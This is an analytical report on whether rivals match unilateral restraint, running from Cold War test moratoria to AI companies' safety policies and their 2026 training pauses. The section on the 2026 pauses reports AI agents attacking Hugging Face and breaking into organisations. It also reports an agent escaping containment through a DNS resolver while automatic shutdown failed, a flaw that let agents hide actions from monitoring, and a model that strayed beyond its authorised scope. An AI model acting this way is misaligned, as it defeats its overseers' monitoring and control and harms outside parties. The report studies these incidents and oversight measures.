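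American officials called the Soviet testing halt "a propaganda ploy" and said that the Soviets had accelerated their testing beforehand. Eisenhower had made a similar complaint in 1958. The officials also insisted on verification first. In a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985), the administration pointed out that Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American test with their own instruments. Gorbachev had already written to Reagan on 5 December, offering to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the offer persuaded Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban.

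The United States still did not stop, so verification cannot have been the only obstacle. The administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons safe, reliable and effective, and it was developing new weapons. A halt would have meant giving up tests it wanted, even if the Soviets had never cheated.

A leader whose restraint brings no response also has to keep defending it to his own side, as Gorbachev did with the testing halt. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that his August extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But they noticed that he had made an unusual effort to justify it to Soviet viewers, and suggested that he might be under pressure at home to resume testing.

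The 1985 Soviet test halt did have some later effects. In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near their main test site, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-sided test halt, much like the first. The Cold War had ended, and this time Congress passed a law that stopped American testing in the autumn of 1992, over the objections of George H. W. Bush's administration.

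### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own while challenging the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

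Three days later the Soviets announced that they had lowered the alert status of their own bombers, according to an American assessment released by the National Security Archive. On 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech, Gorbachev announced matching reductions. He also promised to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the limit of 6,000 in START, the arms treaty the two countries had signed in July. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. Koch calculates that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time.

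The Soviets responded quickly for several reasons. Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016), so they did not need persuading. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describe a small team of Soviet defence and foreign ministry officials whose reasons closely resembled Washington's. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments were afraid of losing track of thousands of small, scattered warheads. Short-range weapons had also lost most of their purpose once the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe dissolved.

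Some of the restraint was more limited than it sounded. A declassified American memo, reposted in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, noted that the 503 missiles Gorbachev took off alert included some that were already out of service. The Americans likewise stood down missiles that START would have retired anyway. According to Sokov and Potter, civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010.

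No inspectors checked that either side destroyed its warheads. Satellites could show that bombers had left the alert areas, but not whether either side intended to dismantle the warheads in its depots. American officials have since questioned whether Russia kept all its promises on ground-launched weapons.

### Where rivals matched restraint and where they did not

| | Tests, 1958–61 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Tests, 1985–87 | Reductions, 1991 |
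|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet Union | United States |
| Response | Ignored, then matched until the first mover resumed | Signed a ban, then secretly expanded | Ignored | Matched |
| Time to respond | 7 months | Over 2 years to sign | No match in 19 months | 3 to 8 days |
| How visible a breach would be | At once, except for small underground tests | Hidden for about 16 years | At once, except for small tests | Partly visible; doubts remain about warheads |
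| Cost of being cheated | Years of test data | Small, given nuclear weapons | Delay to new warheads | Small, given the remaining arsenals |
| Relative strength | United States somewhat ahead | United States ahead in biology | Roughly equal | United States far ahead |
| Relations | A thaw, then the Berlin crisis | Improving | Hostile, but improving | Friendly |

The responses fit the state of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union fairly well. One side matched the other's restraint most quickly and fully when relations were friendliest, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed during a crisis. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits this pattern poorly, because the Soviets expanded it during the détente of the 1970s, when the two countries were also agreeing to limit nuclear missiles.

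Visibility affected how long cheating lasted more than whether a rival matched restraint. The United States could see that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but kept testing. When the Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium in 1961, the United States knew immediately and could respond, whereas the secret Soviet biological weapons programme ran for most of two decades.

The limited harm that Soviet cheating could do helps explain why Nixon and Bush were willing to go first. It does not explain the Soviet response, since the Soviets matched Bush but expanded their programme under Nixon's successors. Relative strength does not explain the response either, since weakness made Khrushchev afraid of inspectors but gave Gorbachev a reason to agree.

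How much the rival stood to lose by matching the restraint seems to have mattered more. In 1991 the Soviets were giving up weapons that had become a burden. In 1985 matching would have stopped an American programme that Reagan wanted, and in the 1970s it would have meant abandoning a technology that Soviet scientists thought was about to become much more powerful. On this evidence, states were more willing to give up ageing weapons than ones they expected to improve. That is discouraging for restraint in AI, because every developer expects AI to improve.

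### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Governments built these weapons, while companies build most frontier AI. A president could order every warhead off American ships, but a chief executive who delays a training run does not bind the company's competitors. However, American AI companies are subject to the same courts and hire one another's staff, so they would find it hard to hide a broken promise for 16 years. Restraint among them should be easier to check than restraint between superpowers. The biological case is more relevant to the United States and China, whose governments have official contacts on AI. Biopreparat looked like a drug company, and either government could suspect that a civilian AI developer in the other country was doing military work.

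AI is also a product, so a company that holds back a model loses customers, which neither superpower did when it stopped testing bombs. Its rivals therefore have a reason to carry on even if they trust it completely. This makes a match like the one in 1991, which suited both sides, less likely. Selling AI does make some of it visible, because anyone can buy access to a released model and measure what it can do. A public release is like an atmospheric test, while training and internal use are more like work in a closed laboratory. In the 1963 treaty, governments banned the tests they could detect, and they moved the others underground. An agreement that covered only public releases could similarly lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use.

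Knowledge of an AI method spreads much faster than nuclear test data did. In 1961 the Americans could match what the Soviets had learned only by running their own tests. A paused AI developer can learn a good deal from its rivals' papers and products, so it loses less if they cheat. But restraint also achieves less when rivals can build on what the paused developer has already published. Soviet weapons scientists could likewise draw on published Western genetics long after the American biological weapons programme had closed.

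Kennedy's objection to keeping laboratories on standby is weaker for AI, because a company that postpones a training run can give its researchers other work and still start the run soon after it decides to. But a rival may not find such a pause reassuring, since the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during a moratorium.

All four cases involve the same two governments, and rivals may respond differently when there are more of them. France, which had joined no moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and China tested in 1964 after rejecting the 1963 treaty. The superpowers could tolerate this because their own arsenals were so much larger. Two AI developers that slowed down together would find it much harder to tolerate a third that was only a few months behind.

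## Do safety commitments by one AI company spread to its competitors?

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first version of Claude. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei feared the consequences of releasing it and chose to keep testing it internally. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of publicity and investment. Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude in March, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

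Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the delay lasted roughly six months and had "real commercial consequences". In a later podcast interview, reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had not wanted to start an arms race. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he added that "probably the world gained a few months". By Perrigo's dates, the world gained about three months at most, because the rest of the delay came after ChatGPT's release and slowed only Anthropic. The account of Anthropic's motives also comes from Amodei himself and is favorable to the company.

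OpenAI did not match Anthropic's restraint, but it had little chance to, because Anthropic kept Claude private and did not announce that it was holding a model back. If OpenAI's staff heard rumours of a strong rival chatbot, they had a reason to hurry.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter described AI developers as "locked in an out-of-control race", according to Contrary Research, an investment-research site.

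No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI came closest to complying, since Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI went on developing products based on GPT-4. The signatories had asked for a joint pause, and none of the companies offered to stop if the others did.

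### How written safety policies spread

Later that year the companies began to make a different promise, to stop only if tests showed that a model was dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes how he and METR developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it to companies. He thought then that many more people could agree on a conditional pause than on an immediate one. He now works at Anthropic and led the latest rewrite of its policy.

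A company with such a policy names the capabilities it considers dangerous, tests its models for them, and promises to strengthen its safeguards before it continues developing or deploys a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and borrowed the idea of numbered levels from laboratories that handle pathogens. For example, a model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Anthropic then had to block requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft, and it promised to pause if it could not do so.

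OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a document similar to Anthropic's policy, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, and most of the others took much longer, although Amodei has said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months.

Governments then sped up the spread of these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish one each before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published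 a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French developer Mistral and three Chinese ones. IBM and Samsung had published only limited documents.

It is hard to say how much of this was imitation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, so their public promise to governments probably influenced them more than Anthropic's example did. METR was also promoting the idea and would have reached some of the companies without Anthropic. The footnotes to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are better evidence of copying. OpenAI acknowledges there that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which risks to track.

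### How similar the policies are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks and counts how many contain each element.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for changing the policy | 12 |
| Protection of weights against theft | 11 |
| Defined levels of dangerous capability | 9 |
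| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for not deploying a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies also worry about much the same risks. Most of them test whether their models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research.

The counts make the policies look more alike than they are, because a company gets credit for an element even if its wording is weak. Eight companies have conditions for halting development. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while NVIDIA refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Cohere's framework deals more with malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophes. xAI has numerical tests for deployment, but one of them allows a model to be dishonest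 in just under half of the cases on a benchmark.

Google DeepMind can judge the risk of a dangerous model acceptable if, among other things, its security measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. A careful competitor would therefore raise the standard Google DeepMind has to meet, and a careless one could lower it.

### The race to the top

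Anthropic argues that competition can push companies to strengthen their safeguards as well as to cut corners, and calls the spread of good practice a "race to the top". Hiring is one way this could work. Anthropic began studying the inner workings of AI models years before the research had any commercial value, and published its results. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he encouraged recruits to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that similar research teams then appeared elsewhere. Customers could also encourage stronger safeguards, since a bank does not want a model that leaks its data or embarrasses it. Karnofsky expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, even if nobody could force them to comply.

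In its explanation of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) claims some success. It says that, besides frameworks, some companies have adopted classifiers like its own, which are automatic filters that block questions about making biological weapons. Karnofsky says classifiers required changes across Anthropic, from rebuilding the systems that serve its models to handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. If rivals took on similar work, then safety practices have spread as well as written commitments. But rivals may have had their own reasons, including the standards in their own frameworks and the fear of a disaster involving their products.

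Critics reply that companies copy the measures that don't set them back. A company can publish a framework, run tests and set up a committee without losing ground to competitors. It loses ground only when it pauses, and it can rewrite the policy before that happens. All twelve companies can change their commitments at any time, and one critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a company that can do this has not committed to pausing.

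Karnofsky accepts much of this description but does not regard it as a failure. He wants the most risk reduction for the least "business pain", because he thinks costly rules with small benefits provoke a backlash and encourage companies to follow the letter of a policy while missing its purpose. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He hoped that practices tried out by companies would be adopted in regulation, and to some extent they have been, since California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks. The disagreement is therefore about what the policies were for, and people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the promise to pause have reason to feel misled.

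### Clauses about competitors

The first proposals for scaling policies already included exceptions. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue despite the danger if others were rushing ahead and it had tried every other way to stop them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promises were therefore always conditional, although many people did not read them that way.

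OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, saying "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

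OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards can do less good once a rival has released something dangerous. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, refusing the same request prevents little. This reasoning applies much better to misuse by customers than to accidents. If OpenAI lost control of one of its own models, a competitor's carelessness would not reduce the harm. Yet the clause covers all the dangerous capabilities that OpenAI tracks, including AI's ability to improve itself.

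OpenAI's clause requires a company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its careless rival, which limits the damage, though less than it seems to. Suppose that the safeguards of three companies stop 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts to misuse their models. If the two careful companies both have this clause, each may weaken its safeguards until they stop just over 60%, as long as it judges that the overall risk has hardly changed. The least careful company has then set the minimum for the other two, although they can't push each other below it.

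Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 pause letter. Under a less noticed passage that may matter more in practice, OpenAI's internal safety group considers, among other factors, the risk already created by other companies' models when it decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. The passage does not require a public acknowledgement.

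### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

The previous version of Anthropic's policy included a promise that, if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training" until the security was good enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections, separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

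An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors lacks such measures. "Highly capable" sets a high bar, since the model must be able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

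Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's markedly better safety measure if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so. This makes the "race to the top" a formal rule, but for the measures that were already most likely to spread.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a careful company that stopped alone would leave the least careful companies to set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

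Anthropic had also found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. He adds that the old policy pressured staff to judge that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could have forced a pause lasting years. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, no one could yet build security good enough to stop the most capable governments.

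Many commenters on Karnofsky's post were unconvinced. One called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions, and another recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A third objected that hardly anyone had mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

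Williams and Freund ended up more favourable. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new reports in which Anthropic must explain why it is going ahead despite the risks. But they identify a change that matters a good deal for how rivals behave. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts lower and will adopt the most demanding safeguards only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

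Whether two companies keep strong safeguards can depend on where they start, even when conditions are otherwise identical. Tit for tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments partly because it began by cooperating. Similarly, two companies that start with strong safeguards, and weaken them only if the other does, can keep them indefinitely. If they instead start with weak safeguards and each waits for the other to improve, both can remain weak indefinitely, even if each would prefer the stronger safeguards.

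### What spread and what did not

Up to early 2026, competitors adopted the safety measures that a company could take alone about as easily as alongside its rivals, such as publishing a framework or filtering questions about pathogens. A pause sets a company back more the faster its rivals are moving, and no company is known to have delayed a model in this period because a competitor had delayed one. Eight companies wrote down conditions for halting development, but none had yet had to show what it would do when a halt would put it at a serious disadvantage.

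Clauses that let a company out of its commitments when rivals are careless also spread, and they became easier to use. Under METR's proposal, a company had to declare that its own work was dangerous before continuing it. OpenAI has to declare that lowering its safeguards would make little difference to the danger. In both cases, the company decides whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic's retreat could spread in the same way. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. However, a written policy does not reliably predict what a company will do. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, about a year before it published any policy.

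The law can hold a company to its promises better than competitors can, but it may also make companies careful about what they promise. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a bold promise could become a legal liability. Anthropic and OpenAI have each put their legal obligations in a separate document. OpenAI (2026) said its document, published in May, applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices the law does not require. Those practices, which include OpenAI's conditions for halting development, are the easiest for a company to abandon if its rivals do not follow.

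## What did competitors do when OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed important work at least six times, while their competitors went on releasing models. Rivals had little opportunity to respond because most of the pauses were short and outsiders usually learned of them late, so the continued releases don't show that rivals ignored restraint.

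| What stopped | How long | Reason or background | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training on new models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | Attack on Hugging Face; a coming model's hacking ability | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same | 18 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Its own models had broken into three organisations | 31 August |
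| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, to 1 October | An agent got out of its test environment | 25 September |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | 28 September |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Protecting the weights, improving alignment | 26 October |

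OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It checked the paused workloads one at a time before restarting them. It also had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

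OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) dates it to late July, so it was over before rivals heard about it. The largest run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes Anthropic's own halt, which covered some RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore slowed parts of their work in the same summer, each after an incident of its own, though the dates alone might suggest that one was following the other.

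OpenAI's September pause came after an agent that was supposed to be offline escaped containment on 20 September, the date given in the company's incident report. During a search task, the agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and to start a new run with better alignment.

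OpenAI restarted its other training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the repaired environments and the company fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted 11 days from the escape, or six from the public announcement. OpenAI did not report the restart until 23 October, in a disclosure covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that stopped in late September to match OpenAI and waited for news of a restart could have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

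OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the follow-up to the original Astra, in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release because of internal test results.

Anthropic's delay of pre-training is the only one of the six that, according to the company, was not a response to an incident. It is also the only one that rivals could have known about for months while it was still in force. Anthropic first disclosed it on 26 October in the risk factors of its prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay made it news. Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

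### What competitors released meanwhile

The table lists notable releases during and shortly after the pauses. The dates for August and September come from 2026 reports by the Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, iClarified, AFP, SiliconANGLE, ASCII.jp and 9to5Google. The dates for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and its November models come from techtrenches.dev. The date for Gemini 4 Neon comes from *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan news site Freedom Bunker.

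| Date | Developer | Release | Work on hold at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta (US) | Muse Glimmer, open weights | OpenAI's largest run |
| 12 August | xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | OpenAI's largest run |
| 21 August | DeepSeek (China) | Experimental V4 Flash | OpenAI's largest run |
| 1 September | Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Four days after OpenAI's restart |
| 2 September | Google (US) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Five days after OpenAI's restart |
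| 3 September | OpenAI (US) | GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers | Six days after its own restart |
| 22 September | Anthropic (US) | Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's escaped run; wider pause not yet announced |
| By 22 September | Xiaomi (China) | MiMo-V2.6, open weights | The same |
| By 29 September | Anthropic (US) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI's most capable models |
| 30 September | Google (US) | Gemini 4 Argon, restricted access | OpenAI's most capable models |
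| 9 November | Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's next pre-training run |
| 18 November | Google (US) | Gemini 4 Neon | Anthropic's next pre-training run |

The table has no European developers because none was competing with OpenAI or Anthropic for the lead.

Models are released months after the work behind them, so a pause that began a few weeks before these models appeared can have had little effect on them. The same delay applies to the companies that paused. OpenAI began rolling out Astra within a week of restarting its largest run, and Anthropic launched two models while pre-training of their successor was on hold.

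Few of the launches came late enough for a rival to have brought forward a finished model to take advantage of a pause. Meta and xAI launched before OpenAI had announced anything, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three days before OpenAI disclosed its September pause. DeepSeek's test model came three days after OpenAI's August announcement and Gemini 4 Argon five days after the September one, which left very little time to reschedule. Google had more time to react to Anthropic's delay, because it released Gemini 4 Neon more than three weeks after Anthropic's prospectus appeared. But Neon was the last of four Gemini 4 models released in about a month, so it looks like part of a series Google had already planned.

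The releases show that no competitor held back a finished product because another company had stopped. Google seems to have ignored the pauses. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Any effect of a pause on training plans would appear in models released in 2027.

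### The calls to slow down and the replies

Employees of AI companies published an open letter on the pace of development on 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack. Amodei was the first head of a frontier company to call for pacing development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. In his view, extra time would be useful now because today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is 6% to 12% of that time.

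He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
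2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. He would keep export controls in the meantime.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. The other two need partners.

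Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and supported independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. The news agency ANI reported that he also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Google DeepMind was already taking part in talks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that OpenAI had been working with DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks.

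Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was the most reluctant. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. These positions are consistent, since a company can delay a model it is worried about without accepting a limit on everyone. The delay also means Meta had shown some restraint before it was asked to, although Zuckerberg did not present it as a response to a competitor.

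On 29 September President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and those measures do not limit how fast a company can train. Amodei's second essay welcomes the accord because it calls for steps like his embedded evaluators.

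### Which promises competitors kept

Competitors copied the promise to admit outside evaluators within days, and that promise has led to some access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

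Evaluators have less access than the companies promised. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but argues that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have trade secrets to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. Most commitments of this kind will probably weaken in the same way. Limited access makes evaluators less useful for their most important job, confirming to rivals that a pause is real.

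No competitor is known to have matched a slowdown. OpenAI's September pause came eight days after Altman agreed with Amodei, but the company said it paused because of the escape, and it restarted once it had fixed the gap. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses and could have been a partial match, but Amodei presents it as holding Anthropic to a higher standard. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman responded with their own proposal, which postponed nothing and did not adopt Anthropic's 14-day rule.

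By November, OpenAI had restarted the training it paused in September, and Google had released a series of frontier models. Agreeing that the industry should slow down had not led either company to do so. Three months may be too short a time to expect a slowdown, since companies could hardly have rewritten their training schedules in that time, and talks about common standards are the sort of preparation that would come first.

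### What the two November proposals would limit

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, asked for different limits on 30 November. Amodei would regulate how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, while Altman and Brockman would regulate how capable AI may become before its developer proves that it is safe.

In his second essay, Amodei's main proposal for slowing development is a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to develop a more capable one. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. He wants it to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next, and compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. He also calls for independent audits of the risk assessments that companies would have to make. He rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian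 states might then build powerful AI first.

If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations of AI-built AI a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's own 14-day rule 26. Because training does take time, the 14-day rule does little to limit the number of generations today. It would limit them more if AI did nearly all the work and the time between models shrank to weeks.

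OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to focus on "monitorability", or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

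They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next words (or parts of words), so lower is better. A model that gives each of those words a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has decided to publish its own progress, although competitors could learn from the figures.

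A developer can calculate perplexity with little compute, and the result is harder to dispute than a judgement about danger. But companies would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also mostly reflects pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that stopped at a perplexity threshold could continue to make its model more dangerous. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, and much would depend on which ones.

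Under Amodei's plan, every company would wait 60 days, so the leader would stay roughly as far ahead as it was. OpenAI's capability threshold would stop the leader first and let the others continue until they reached it, so the gap would narrow until someone showed that its safeguards were good enough to go further. The leader therefore has more to lose from OpenAI's plan, unless it is also the best at proving safety. Amodei's plan, however, requires somebody to check what each company does privately with its newest model.

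One reason OpenAI gives for wanting common rules is that it makes serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This applies to both plans, since a company that holds back cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law is one obstacle to finding out what competitors did. On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the complaint's name for Musk's AI company). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. According to the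 complaint, subscribers are paying for products that would otherwise have improved faster (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

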